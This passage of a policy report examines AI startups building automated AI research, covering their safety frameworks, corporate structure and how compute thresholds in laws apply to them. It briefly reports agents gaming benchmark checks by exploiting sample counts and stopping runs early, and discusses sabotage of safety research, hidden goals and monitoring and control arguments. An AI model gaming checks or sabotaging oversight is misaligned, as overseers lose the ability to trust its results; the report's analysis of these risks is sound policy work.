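The startup could instead take its own first year as the baseline. To double that pace, it would need a 400-fold increase in a single year. A company that relied on agents from the beginning would therefore set a far higher threshold than Anthropic's, because its baseline would already include AI's contribution. Using that baseline would also conflict with Anthropic's wording, which calls for one without significant help from AI, but a startup that follows the wording has to find its baseline elsewhere.

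A startup would also need time to measure progress over several generations of models. Mirendil had finished only one model by October, while Anthropic sets its baseline from progress over at least three generations. METR's assessment of Anthropic used internal records of training runs, computing use and benchmark scores, along with forecasts and staff interviews. A startup has some of these data from its first day, and its agents may log their work in great detail, but it cannot have a long history of them.

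Under Anthropic's wording, a doubling that a company expects also counts, however far off it is. A startup founded to build self-improving AI presumably expects one at some point. It could be over the threshold on the day it adopts the policy, or it could treat its mission statement as a hope rather than an expectation and wait for firmer evidence.

OpenAI's High level would be easier to apply, and by their own accounts two of the startups may already have reached it. The threshold is help equivalent to giving each researcher a good research engineer. Mirendil says it built Mirendil-Base with one researcher, and Discovery Loop claims tenfold productivity, both of which suggest more help than that. But OpenAI compares its researchers with their own productivity in 2024, when none of the startups existed.

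A startup that rents Astra starts with a model that OpenAI has already rated High for self-improvement. OpenAI responds to that rating by tightening security, which protects the weights from theft. That response does not require customers to measure the pace of their own research or monitor their agents for sabotage.

For a threshold to work at a startup, the company would have to regularly compare its whole system of agents, including rented models, with a baseline from outside the company. Anthropic has begun publishing the kind of figures that a small company could also produce. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI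 research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Calculating such a share doesn't require data from before a company used AI, but the company would have to decide what counts as leading a project.

### Who has to follow a framework

A framework applies only to the company that adopts it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covered the automation work that Harsh Mehta led there, but it does not cover his work at Mirendil. The other founders who came from large laboratories also left their employers' frameworks behind. These founders know how the frameworks work and could write a good one, but a new company has no risk officer, testing schedule or channel for reporting violations unless its founders create them.

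A company can also change its framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic has published nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026. It records the differences each time, which makes the changes easier to follow than at a company that only replaces the document.

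In March 2025, Anthropic set one threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher and another at a dramatic acceleration of progress. Crossing the entry-level threshold would have required a written case showing how the company had dealt with the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. The current version has no entry-level test, and its test for replacing staff is met only by models that could replace all of them.

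The same rewrite changed when Anthropic commits to pause. In the original version, Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if it was well short of the next threshold or the required safeguards were ready. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer pauses while others go ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections" will set the pace. It says it remains free to pause and would strongly consider it, but it commits to a delay in only two situations. In the first, Anthropic is about to have a model past the research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model,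 or is close to having one, has strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match.

A startup that has signed no commitments and falls outside the rules could still weaken both of Anthropic's commitments. If a small company might secretly be close to fully automating research, Anthropic will find it harder to show that no competitor is near. And if that company has poor safeguards, Anthropic can no longer say that all its competitors have good ones.

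Anthropic had some reason to revise its tests. It says the research threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize", and the dispute over 1.97 supports this. The old threshold also rested on weak evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show it. Still, Anthropic itself replaced the threshold, just as it was struggling to show that its models fell below it. A startup with one main project and no outside reviewer would face a stronger temptation to do the same.

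### What copying a framework would achieve

The published frameworks leave out much that other dangerous industries write down. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave supporting quotations and suggested improvements for each score. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

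They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice found anywhere among the twelve on every criterion. The answer was 51%. The results differ by area:

| Area | Median score | Score with the best practices of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% |

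The scores compare a young field with industries that have had decades to develop their methods, so a low score does not prove recklessness. The study also measures what companies have written, and they may do more or less in practice. It predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety framework.

Governance is the part of these frameworks that a startup could copy most from, and some of the measures are easy to adopt. Of the twelve companies, only Anthropic documented a role resembling a dedicated risk executive, and seven scored zero on internal audit. A company with 43 employees could appoint a risk officer in a day, though an independent audit team would be harder to staff. Some of Anthropic's other arrangements are harder for a startup to copy. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, several times Discovery Loop's entire staff, partly so that they can object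 if the public version leaves out too much. A startup could show its reports to everyone, but nearly all the readers would be working on the project under review.

Copying existing frameworks would help the startups least with the dangers closest to their work. Stelling and colleagues found that safeguards against losing control of an AI system were badly underdeveloped, with companies mostly describing open research questions. Most companies scored near zero on looking for unidentified risks, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many were vague about the decision to pause, using phrases such as "may consider". A startup running hundreds of agents on its own training code would have to write those parts of its framework largely from scratch.

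## What the startups have published about safety

A search up to December 5, 2026, found no safety framework from Recursive, Mirendil or Discovery Loop. They may have unpublished policies, and because the companies are so new, they may still be writing their frameworks.

A company can show concern for safety by stating good intentions, hiring people who have worked on safety, or choosing a legal form that gives weight to the public interest. But outsiders can't learn from any of these what the company would do if one of its models turned out to be dangerous. They would need a policy that sets thresholds and the consequences of crossing them.

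| | Recursive | Mirendil | Discovery Loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated intention | Will "prioritize safety" (May 2026) | Founders see self-improvement as a risk to supervise (June 2026) | None found |
| Staff with safety experience | Co-founder Jeff Clune | None found in a safety role | None found in a safety role |
| Special legal form | None found | None found | Public benefit corporation |
| Policy with thresholds and consequences | None found | None found | None found |

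### Recursive

Recursive has published the most about safety. In May, Recursive promised on its home page to "prioritize safety" throughout its work. In a July press release announcing a cloud contract, Amazon (2026) described Recursive's product as AI that experiments on "how to safely improve itself". Neither text mentions a test, a limit on the research or a person responsible for safety.

Jeff Clune goes further in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, an undated essay that was online by May. He writes that he has lost sleep over the risks, but he expects benefits such as cures for diseases to outweigh them. He also thinks somebody will build self-improving AI whatever he does, so people who care about safety should be among the builders. The second argument supports Recursive only if the company is more careful than whoever would otherwise build it first. Outsiders can't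 judge this without knowing what Recursive would refuse to do.

Clune also argues that the methods behind self-improving AI can make AI safer. He cites existing work such as Rainbow Teaming, which automatically generates a wide variety of prompts meant to make a model misbehave, so that developers can fix the weaknesses. Recursive could test each version of its system this way before that version starts changing the next. But someone would still have to decide which failures are bad enough to stop the work, and Clune doesn't explain who would decide or on what grounds. He promises only that Recursive will expand its safety efforts "as needed".

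The essay also raises a danger particular to Recursive's approach. The company relies on open-ended algorithms, which keep producing new things instead of working toward a fixed goal, and Clune has co-written papers on how such algorithms can surprise their designers. These surprises are a problem for capability thresholds, because a test of hacking skills won't detect an ability that nobody thought to test for. A framework for Recursive would need regular searches for unexpected abilities, which most of the large companies' frameworks barely cover. Clune has helped develop an automatic method for such searches, so Recursive may be better equipped than most companies to write that part of a framework.

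Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* reports new records on three benchmarks. One measures how fast a system can train a small language model to a set standard, and Recursive cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. The company also published files from the runs, which other researchers could search for reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the intended task. But the benchmarks are small problems with clear measures of success, so the files reveal little about how the agents would behave with more freedom.

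### Mirendil and Discovery Loop

Mirendil's founders see recursive self-improvement as a problem people can supervise and need not avoid, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Anthropic researchers raise $200M for self-improving AI* (2026). It is unclear how they would supervise it. When Mirendil built its first model, one researcher decided which results to trust. This checks the quality of the research but would not necessarily reveal an agent doing something it shouldn't. Mirendil's November funding announcement describes hundreds of agents on its Lor platform writing code and running experiments for days at a time, which is far more work than one person could read. Supervising them would require automatic monitoring, which the announcement doesn't mention.

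The founders' jobs at Anthropic were to build automated research, not to work on safety. Behnam Neyshabur co-led a team there that aimed to build an AI scientist, as MoveTheNeedle.news reports, and Harsh Mehta built the first version of Anthropic's internal platform for AI research, at times alone. They probably know as well as anyone what automated research can do, which would help them judge its risks.

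Lor is open only to invited users, so Mirendil can choose its first customers. The announcement gives no safety reason for this restriction and no condition for lifting it.

Dean does not mention safety in his December 2 post about Discovery Loop, although he says the company is "starting to close the loop". The investor Jordan Jacobs published excerpts in *Radical Reads* from Dean's launch announcement in August, and they don't mention safety either. Companies write such posts to attract staff and investors, so the omission is weak evidence about what Discovery Loop does internally.

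Discovery Loop could base a safety policy on its custom software, which gives it "complete control" over how people and agents write code and when and where experiments run. Dean presents the software as a way to work faster, but it could also log every change and stop an experiment that went wrong. The company plans to be its own first customer, so a useful policy would have to cover models that do research inside the company before any outsider can use them.

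### What a public benefit corporation must do

Discovery Loop is a Delaware public benefit corporation, according to the newsletter The AI Corner. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Directors of an ordinary corporation can spend money on safety if they expect it to help the business in the long run, while directors of a public benefit corporation can do so even when it leaves the stockholders worse off.

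*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, a paper from the European Corporate Governance Institute, explains that Anthropic chose this form out of concern that directors' usual duties would make it harder for them to put safety first.

The law allows directors to be cautious but doesn't require it. A court will accept their decision if they were well informed, had no personal stake in it, and did not choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. Suppose Discovery Loop's agents find a training method that halves the cost of the next model but makes the model harder to monitor. The board could reject the method and accept lower profits, or adopt it, arguing that cheaper research will produce new medicines sooner. Either decision would probably survive a lawsuit.

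How much weight safety gets depends largely on which public benefit the charter names. Dean describes the company's aim as bringing the benefits of science and technology to the world "much faster". If the charter has similar wording, the public benefit and the stockholders' interests would both favor speed. Directors would then weigh safety mainly as part of the interests of people the company might harm.

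At a private company, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the duty. At the roughly $10 billion valuation under discussion in August, that would mean $200 million worth of stock. A lead investor might hold that much, and the more than 200 individuals who joined Discovery Loop's funding round could pool their shares. Members of the public can't sue to enforce the duty, but they could sue under ordinary liability law if the company injured them. The directors must report to stockholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but the law doesn't require them to publish the report. Since 2020, stockholders have been able to remove the public benefit from a charter by an ordinary majority vote.

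In a law journal article, Weiss (2026) uses the term "Aligned Structuring" for arrangements of control and profit that aim to put public interests ahead of profit. A public benefit corporation does less on its own, because its directors only have to balance public interests against profit. Some AI companies have gone further, such as Anthropic, which added an independent trust that helps choose its board. Discovery Loop's announcements mention no such body, so presumably its founders and investors choose the directors.

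### Magic's policy

Magic, the small lab that joined the Seoul commitments in 2025, shows that a startup can publish a policy with thresholds. It named the policy the AGI Readiness Policy, after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Magic's aims are close to those of the other three. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes the company's goal as the best model for coding and "autonomous AI R&D".

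Magic chose a trigger that was easy to check. If one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test, Magic would need to have a full set of tests for dangerous abilities ready, or halt further development until it did.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policy of Magic, a startup, with those of eleven other companies. Magic's policy covered cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and keep themselves running, and possibly biological weapons. Meta's policy covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so it left out automated AI research.

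Magic's policy also had seven of the nine elements that METR looked for, while Nvidia's and Cohere's had three each. Magic's lacked a condition for canceling a planned release and a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. A model can look safer than it is if testers give it poor instructions or too few tools.

By September 2026, Magic was training models with about a trillion parameters and looked forward to releasing one. It had promised to develop detailed tests of dangerous abilities before deploying a frontier coding model, so these were not yet due. But its commitment to halt development did not depend on a release. Good coding models now score well above 50% on LiveCodeBench, so Magic has probably passed its trigger or soon will. Its September post gives no LiveCodeBench score or results from tests of dangerous abilities. In a footnote, Magic says it plans to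 release an updated policy covering conditions for deployment, safety requirements during reinforcement learning, and its approach to alignment research.

### METR's template for smaller developers

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a policy template for companies whose models are well behind the most capable ones. Companies using it start with cheap tests and add expensive ones only if a model does well enough to warrant them.

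In the first stage, the company runs public tests of general ability, such as answering questions, mathematics and programming. It also runs inexpensive tests related to particular dangers. The tests for biological weapons might be questions about laboratory procedures, and those for automated AI research might be programming or machine-learning engineering tasks. The company sets a limit for each score. As long as a model stays below every limit and the company hasn't specially trained it on chemical or biological data, the company needs to do little more than publish the scores with each release, forecast how much computing power it would take for a model to exceed a limit, and consult an outside auditor every few months.

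The second stage starts when any one score reaches its limit. The company must then make a serious effort to draw out the model's dangerous abilities, for example by giving it extra training and connecting it to tools. Before training a more capable model, it must also get outsiders to approve a written argument that the new model won't cross a dangerous threshold before the safeguards are ready.

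The company repeats the full tests at least every six months, and whenever a new model has at least four times the effective computing of the last one it tested. Magic's figures show why it matters to count efficiency as well as chips at a research company:

| Magic's model | Training computation | Efficiency of the method |
|---|---|---|
| V4, July 2026 | 1.91 × 10^24 FLOP | 1 |
| V5, September 2026 | 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP | 24 |

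V5 used less computation than V4, but its effective computation was about 20 times V4's (24 × 1.63 ÷ 1.91). The template would require new tests for V5, whereas a rule based only on raw computation would classify V5 as the smaller model.

The strictest requirements apply to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Before using such a model, even internally, the company must publish a plan for how its alignment methods will keep up with the model's abilities. It also needs a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that the model will not take actions such as sabotaging safety research or releasing other models without safeguards. The company can argue that the model is unable to do these things, that its controls would stop the model, or that the model is aligned. Before developing such a model, the company must have security strong enough to keep the most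 capable government hackers from stealing the weights.

These startups would probably exceed the first stage's limits from the start. The example limits are below the performance of the best models of early 2024, and the reference score for LiveCodeBench is 48.8%, from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Recursive's system has already beaten a record that took people two years to set on one machine-learning task. METR left the numbers blank, so a startup could enter higher limits. But if it kept raising them as rivals' models improved, it could stay in the first stage indefinitely while its own models grew more dangerous. A startup would also have to extend the template to agents that run on other companies' models, because METR wrote it for a company's own models.

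The security requirement would be by far the hardest to meet. Even Anthropic will not commit to similar protection on its own, and a company with 43 employees is in a far weaker position. The template requires a company to halt frontier development if it cannot confirm, within four weeks of starting the full tests, that its security is adequate. A startup that adopted the text unchanged might have to halt development just as its product began to work.

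A company with $650 million or more could easily carry out other parts. It could name one person responsible for the tests, let staff report violations anonymously and pay for an outside audit every year. It could also publish a description of its research agents' abilities and alignment, including agents it uses only internally. METR warns that the second stage may still be too weak for companies building the most advanced models.

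### Scorecards

Publishing a safety policy also allows outsiders to grade the company. A later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still covers the same twelve companies, including Magic but none of the three startups. SaferAI's scores, like METR's comparison, are based on published policies, so a startup without one gets no score.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, grades companies on a wider range of practices in its AI Safety Index. The December 2025 edition covered eight large developers and appeared before any of the three startups launched. Such an index could give a startup a low grade for publishing nothing, which a comparison of policies cannot do.

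## How much computing a startup can buy, and what the thresholds count

Laws can apply to a company that publishes nothing about safety, and whether the state and EU laws cover a developer depends partly on how much computation it uses for training. Recursive, Discovery Loop and Mirendil each have enough money to train a model above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and probably above the states' 10^26. They may never do so, because automated research can use a lot of computing without using much of it to train any one model.

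### Why lawmakers chose training computation

A developer can work out a model's training compute before training starts, from the planned numbers of parameters and tokens, but has to build and test the model to learn what it can do. A rule based on a compute threshold can therefore take effect while there is still time to prepare safeguards, and the developer knows in advance whether the rule applies.

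Training computation also gives a rough idea of a model's ability. With a given method, more computation makes a model better at predicting text, and the improvement is smooth enough that developers use small runs to forecast the results of large ones. A high threshold also excludes small firms and university groups, which will not spend tens of millions of dollars on a training run by accident.

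The exact numbers are less well justified. President Biden used a threshold of 10^26 in his October 2023 executive order on AI. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), a critique of rules that focus on models, calls the figure arbitrary. The threshold was twice the training computation of Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023 in the data used in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). The order is no longer in force, but the three states adopted the same number.

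### From dollars to FLOP

Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of recent years, can do about 10^15 operations a second. In practice a training run might achieve 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Over the 3,600 seconds in an hour, one chip does

10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP.

At that rate, 10^23 FLOP takes about 70,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $140,000 if a chip rents for $2 an hour. The cost rises in proportion to the computation, so 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million and 10^26 FLOP about $140 million.

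Actual prices for the same chip were somewhat higher in late 2026. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers were paying $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised rate was $3.53.

Newer chips do more work per hour. Vergnes (2026), in *Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, describes training a small language model with 3.85 billion parameters on 65.3 billion tokens. The run took 43 hours and cost $998 on eight rented B200s, from the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100. At six operations per parameter per token, it used 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, or 4.4 × 10^18 per chip-hour, which is three times the figure for the H100. Each B200 cost about $2.90 an hour.

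Magic paid nearly four times as much per operation as Vergnes for a larger project, spending about $4 million on 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP using Nvidia's GB200 systems. Part of the difference probably comes from size, since a trillion-parameter model has to run across many chips that constantly exchange data.

| Chip and price | Cost of 10^23 FLOP | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
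| H100 at $2 an hour | $140,000 | $14 million | $140 million |
| H100 at $2.74 (transactions) | $190,000 | $19 million | $190 million |
| H100 at $3.53 (advertised) | $245,000 | $25 million | $245 million |
| B200, at Vergnes's cost | $66,000 | $6.6 million | $66 million |
| GB200, at Magic's cost | $245,000 | $25 million | $245 million |

These costs may soon fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply of advanced chips. The figures cover only a single successful run and exclude failed attempts, staff and data.

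The count of operations is less exact than a legal threshold makes it look. The usual factor of six includes two operations per parameter for each token the model processes, a multiplication and an addition, plus about four more to calculate how the parameters should change. It leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to others in the text. Some measuring tools also treat a combined multiplication and addition as one operation, which halves the total. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from the research institute Epoch AI, counts it as two.

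Such choices can decide whether a model is covered. By Magic's count, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro took 9.67 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. Attention or later training could easily add the 3.4% needed to put it over 10^25.

### What Recursive's $410 million buys

On July 28 Recursive announced a multi-year, $410 million agreement to run its research system on Amazon's cloud. At $2 an hour, that would buy 205 million H100-hours, enough for about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. At the other prices in the table, it would buy between 1.7 × 10^26 and 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP. All of these totals are above the states' threshold and at least 17 times the EU's.

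The real total could be higher, because customers usually pay less when they commit for years. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared contracts for data-center capacity and found that customers who committed for five years or longer paid between a quarter and just under half of short-term prices. The total could also be lower, because part of Recursive's money may go to storage, networking and ordinary processors.

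How soon Recursive could cross the thresholds depends on how many chips it rents at once. If the agreement ran for three years and Recursive used the same number of chips throughout, it would have about 7,800 H100s at any time. With all of them working on one model, it would reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about five weeks and the states' threshold of 10^26 in a year. The company could shorten those times by renting more chips at first and fewer later, and Amazon presents this flexibility as an advantage of its cloud. Recursive could therefore cross the EU threshold with one ordinary project, but to cross the states' threshold it would have to use a large part of the contract's computing on a single model.

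In the agreement, Amazon instead expects Recursive to run many research loops in parallel, each generating the next experiment, and so to do months of research in days. Each threshold, however, applies to one model at a time. The laws differ on which preliminary runs count toward a model's total, but none adds up all of a company's unrelated experiments.

The experiments in such a loop can be tiny. The sample output in *Autoresearch*, a guide to the code of Karpathy's program, shows the chip working at 45.6% of its capacity, which comes to about 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP over a five-minute run. Recursive's 3 × 10^26 FLOP would be enough for two billion such experiments, and each would fall below the EU threshold by a factor of more than 70 million.

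Experiments that look for real improvements are often longer, and researchers have to repeat them. Bakouch (2026), in *the era of (auto) research*, described two AI agents that competed with human researchers to find faster training methods, in runs of 15 to 20 minutes each. The AI company Prime Intellect accepted an agent's claimed improvement only if the average of eight runs beat the target by a set margin. It had tightened its rules after agents in earlier tests exploited the number of samples to pass and stopped runs too early. Even on eight chips, a 20-minute run uses only about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, so eight runs use about 3 × 10^19.

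Small training runs can also help plan a large one. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, an open project to train language models, ran just over 1,000 small experiments to choose the data for one big run. The team sorted its text into 200 groups by topic and quality, trained small models on different mixtures of these groups, and used the models' scores to estimate which mixture would work best at full scale. An automated laboratory could run such searches continuously, for every part of a model's design.

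Suppose Recursive divided its 3 × 10^26 FLOP like this:

| Use | Total FLOP | How it divides | FLOP per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the agents | 1.5 × 10^26 | No training | None |
| Experiments | 7.5 × 10^25 | 75,000 small models | 10^21 |
| Larger models | 7.5 × 10^25 | 10 models | 7.5 × 10^24 |

The company would use three times the states' computation threshold in total, but each model would stay below the EU's threshold. An efficient research program might look like this even if the company were not trying to avoid the law.

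Magic has worked this way for nearly two years. To judge a change in method, it trains three models of different sizes and checks whether the benefit seems likely to hold in larger ones. It does a run at a tenth of full scale every few weeks and a full-scale run every few months. Its four full-scale runs from late 2024 to September 2026 total 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which would be below 10^25 FLOP even if a regulator counted all four as a single model.

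Press accounts of Mirendil-Base give its cost but not its training computation. At the prices in the table, $10 million buys between 4 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but only part of that budget went to the final run. If half did, that run used between 2 × 10^24 and 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put the model below both thresholds.

Mirendil's larger models may be different. The biggest, Mirendil-Base-XL, was still in training in October, and 杨 reports that it was progressing as the company expected. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost $25 million at Magic's rate, about 2% of what Mirendil has raised. The company probably has access to enough hardware, since it has a multi-year agreement for Google Cloud's chips, according to MoveTheNeedle.news.

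### Where ability and training computation come apart

A compute threshold works best if models with similar training computation have similar abilities. Better methods weaken that link. Several strong open models already sit below 10^25 FLOP, by the usual estimate for pretraining:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arcee Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |
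| Magic V5 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 2.9 × 10^24 |
| Microsoft MAI-Base-1 | 35 billion | 30 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3 Ultra | 55 billion | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 |

The sizes for Trinity come from the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) and those for Microsoft's model from the reference page *mai 1*. Magic compiled the rest. Microsoft trained its model in five steps, and the table covers only the first, so the model's total computing is higher than the table shows.

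Magic's V5 used about a sixth of DeepSeek's computation and predicted text better in Magic's tests. Magic estimates that matching V5 with DeepSeek's method would cost over $100 million, which would buy more than 4 × 10^25 FLOP at Magic's own cost per operation. By this estimate, a model that needs a sixth of the EU threshold with Magic's method would need more than four times the threshold with DeepSeek's.

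The comparison mostly covers prediction, and Magic gives less weight to subjects such as local news and sports. But after a short period of reinforcement learning, V5 also solved 72% of a private set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Magic's efficiency put V5 ahead of a model from a much larger training run, but not at the frontier. Magic has tested its method only up to 1.63 × 10^24 FLOP, so the size of its advantage in larger runs is uncertain.

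A model can also do more if its operator uses more computation to run it. Epoch AI allows up to 10 billion tokens and seven days for each attempt at a task in MirrorCode, its test of building whole programs. Running a model takes roughly two FLOP per active parameter per token, so a model with 50 billion active parameters would use about 10^21 FLOP on an attempt that took all 10 billion tokens. That is two-thirds of what Vergnes needed to train a model. The true figure can be lower if the software reuses earlier calculations.

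If a company ran 300 agents and each used that budget every week, together they would use about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. The agents could use all of it to write code, test ideas and correct their mistakes without adding to the model's training total. A startup could even do this with a rented model, without training anything itself.

Distillation gives a small model some of a large model's ability, using far less computation than it took to train the large model. Suppose DeepSeek V4 Pro generates 10 billion tokens of worked solutions, and a developer trains an existing 8-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the solutions takes about 10^21 FLOP and training on them about 5 × 10^20, a total of less than a six-thousandth of the computation DeepSeek used to pretrain V4 Pro. The small model would not match V4 Pro, but it could become much better at the kind of problem in the solutions.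 Distilling into a model the size of Recursive's Flint would take even less computation for training.

A developer can also continue training somebody else's model directly. Mind Lab, a Chinese laboratory with about 30 people, started from an existing model, GLM-5.1, and used fewer than 300 chips to build Macaron-V1-Preview, a 749-billion-parameter model for agents. SuanNi's *Agent Harness Model Achieves Frontier Performance at <1% Compute Cost* reports that the computing cost was less than 1% of that of comparable models. Mind Lab's saving depends on the much larger amount that GLM's developer had already spent.

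A small amount of extra training can greatly improve a model's performance on a narrow task. Mercor (2026) nearly doubled an open model's score on Mercor's own test of office work by training it on fewer than 1,000 tasks. A version of GLM-4.7 trained on about 2,000 tasks ranked first in corporate law. Mercor sells expert-written training data, so it has a commercial interest in the result, and gains on one company's test may not carry over to other work. But a startup that wants agents to do AI research may only need improvement on a narrow set of tasks.

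Whether such a model crosses a threshold depends on whether the computation used to train the model it was built on is counted. Epoch AI's database of notable models includes that computation and records later fine-tuning separately. Under that convention, Macaron's total includes all of GLM-5.1's. If a rule counted only the computation Mind Lab did itself, Macaron's total would be tiny. Legislators have to choose between treating a small company as a large developer because of a model it downloaded and ignoring most of the computation behind the company's own model.

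### How many models will cross the thresholds

The thresholds cover a growing number of models as large training runs become more common. In April 2025 Kumar and Manning put the number of public models at about 30 above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. They then forecast the totals for the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 models | 103–306 |
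| 10^26 FLOP | 81 models | 45–148 |

Kumar and Manning started with the total computation available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They set aside a share for training models that developers release, and divided that share among models of different sizes following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Their data covered only notable models, so they considered their middle estimates more likely to be too low than too high.

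The forecast covers only released models, so it leaves out much of what an automated research company would do. It assigns 60% of AI computing in 2025 and 2026, and 70% in 2027 and 2028, to other uses, mainly running models and doing experiments. If Recursive followed the 2025–2026 split, it would have about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP left for released models, enough to cross the states' threshold only if nearly all of it went into a single model. A company founded to do research would probably use a larger share of its computing for experiments and agents than the industry as a whole.

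*Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, tells companies that "analysts" expect about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's forecast of 81 models by the end of 2028 falls between those numbers. The firm doesn't name the analysts or describe their methods, so readers can't check whether the counts include unreleased models or models outside the United States.

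The number of models above a threshold also differs from the number of companies with legal duties. One developer may train ten of these models, and some may never be available in the places that regulate them. Kumar and Manning point out that companies that modify a large model might have duties too, which would raise the number of companies covered.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds usually defend them as a first filter. A regulator cannot test every model, so it uses computation to pick out the few that deserve attention and then examines what those models can do. If a model above the threshold turns out to be harmless, the regulator can release its developer from some of the requirements. The filter is easy to apply, and a company would find it hard to hide the records of its chips and cloud bills. The threshold also exempts people like Vergnes, who can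 train a model from scratch for $998, so they don't need a lawyer to do it.

This argument can hold even as algorithms improve, because large companies can also find or copy efficient methods and apply them with much more computing. In that case, the most capable models will still tend to be those trained with the most computation, even if the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling. GPT-6 Astra's lead over V5 in mathematics is consistent with that.

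But only models that cross the threshold get a second look, so it can excuse a harmless model but cannot catch a dangerous one below the threshold. *Data-Centric AI Governance* argues that more efficient training makes such misses likely, because total operations may not match the risks that lawmakers care about. It adds that most well-known commercial developers do not publish how much computation they use for training, so outsiders often rely on estimates. A law can solve the disclosure problem by requiring companies to keep records, but those records would still count only operations.

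If lawmakers lowered the threshold as methods improved, the law could end up covering many of the university groups and small firms that the threshold was meant to exempt. If Magic's fiftyfold gain over DeepSeek became common, a threshold meant to cover the same ability would have to fall from 10^25 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is less than GPT-3 used in 2020. At Vergnes's rate, a run of that size would cost about $130,000.

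Kumar and Manning consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date. If it covered every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute, they expect it would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year, a steady number for a regulator to handle. But it would also be more likely to miss the startups, because it would rise as the largest run grew. Once that run reached 10^27 FLOP, a model would need at least 10^26 FLOP to be covered, however good its training method.

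The filter argument also assumes that the danger comes from a particular model. That is reasonable for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, since its abilities exist once training ends. With automated research, the worry is how fast a company can go from one model to the next, which depends on all of its computing, including what it uses for discarded experiments and for running agents. Under a threshold for single models, two startups could each use 3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, and only the one that put a third of it into a single model would be covered. Some proposals would therefore consider a company's spending on research.

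## The laws of California, New York and Illinois

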